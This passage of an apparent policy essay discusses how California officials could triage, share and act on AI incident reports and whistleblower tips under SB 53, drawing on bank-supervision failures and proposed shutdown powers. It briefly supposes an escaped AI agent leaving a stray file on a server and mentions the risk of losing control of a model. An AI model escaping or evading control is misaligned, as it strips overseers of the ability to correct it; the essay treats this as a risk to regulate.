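California has specified what developers must send it in more detail than how officials should respond. In their Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say the law relies on companies to manage risk and empowers government to verify their claims. They say the early choices that will affect the state's work for years include how to decide which information about incidents deserves attention first. They also say California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

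The law offers little guidance on triage. The provision, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, tells the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but it sets no time limit for the review and does not say what should follow.

Wells Fargo's examiners ranked warnings by category, and sales practices were in a low one. An office concerned with catastrophes that used a similar method would probably give little attention to a stray file on a software server. It would do better to ask what the worst explanation for a warning is and how easily someone could rule it out. If there is a 5% chance that the file came from an escaped agent, and one request for a log would settle the question, the office should make that request before spending a week on a late disclosure form.

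Weak signals can also add up. As an invented example, suppose one developer in 20 has a serious hidden problem, and a certain kind of odd signal appears in 60% of months at developers with such a problem and in 20% of months at those without one. One signal raises the chance of a serious problem from 5% to about 14%. Three signals of different kinds in the same month, if they are independent and each has these same rates, raise it to about 59%. If three offices each hold one of these signals and don't share them, each would see a 14% chance and might reasonably wait.

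California splits its signals this way, since developers report to the emergency office and covered employees report catastrophic risks to the attorney general. The law lets either office pass on incident reports and employees' disclosures but doesn't require it. The Institute for Law & AI urges the two to work closely together. A shared list of signals for each developer would be a simple start. The attorney general's staff could enter a tip's subject and rough date without the source's name, and leave out the date if only a few people could have known.

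Somebody must also understand what the signals mean, which the inspectors at Davis-Besse did not. California has begun to hire such people. The California Council on Science and Technology placed one AI adviser in the emergency office and another in the Department of Technology in June 2026, according to CCST (2026). The emergency office's adviser, Michael Chen, came from the evaluator METR and works on critical safety incidents and the risks of internal deployment. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* reports that the attorney general's office also announced it was hiring an AI expert.

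One adviser can't investigate five developers, and the state will have to compete with those developers to hire more. Chen co-wrote the Carnegie report before he joined the emergency office. Two other people credited on the report have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Deadlines for officials would help, but a deadline for closing a case can tempt staff to close it unsolved, much as the OCC closed its demand about complaint handling in 2013. Since 2017, the OCC has recorded and tracked every whistleblower case in a single office, whose staff have 30 days to close each one. Its large-bank supervisors must also analyse complaints and whistleblower cases at least once a year. A safer rule would set a short deadline for the first decision, say three days, and put a named official in charge until somebody has checked that the company fixed the problem. Shortening the developer's deadline from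 15 days to two will achieve little if officials then leave the report unread for months.

Officials also need to be able to review old decisions. The OCC's reviewers could not find the records of the 14 hotline cases that examiners had sampled in 2010. Under a new California law, AI auditors will have to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The state could apply the same rule to its own offices. It could also reopen ten randomly chosen closed warnings a year and check whether staff had been right to close them, to learn something about failures that never became disasters.

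California's system is weakest in its power to compel companies to act. The attorney general's mandate over dangers that break no law is unclear, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that the emergency office lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The November recommendations would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, that a developer could challenge the order in court, and that the emergency office would investigate after each order and update its safety guidance.

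The alert of June 27 would probably not have met that test. An official who disagreed with the on-call staff would have needed a smaller power, such as an order to pause one test for 48 hours, keep every log and answer written questions. Without such intermediate powers, officials must choose between a request and an emergency order that a court may overturn, and they will usually choose the request. Some of the recommendations fall between these two options. According to Wiblin, companies would have to prove that they comply with the state's standards, and a court could forbid further development until they did.

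None of this is law yet, and it may not be for some time. Wiblin points out that a bill passed next year would by default take effect in January 2028. Legislators could make it effective on signature, but only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed by a simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended. Until a law takes effect, the emergency office will have to rely on developers' willingness to answer its questions.
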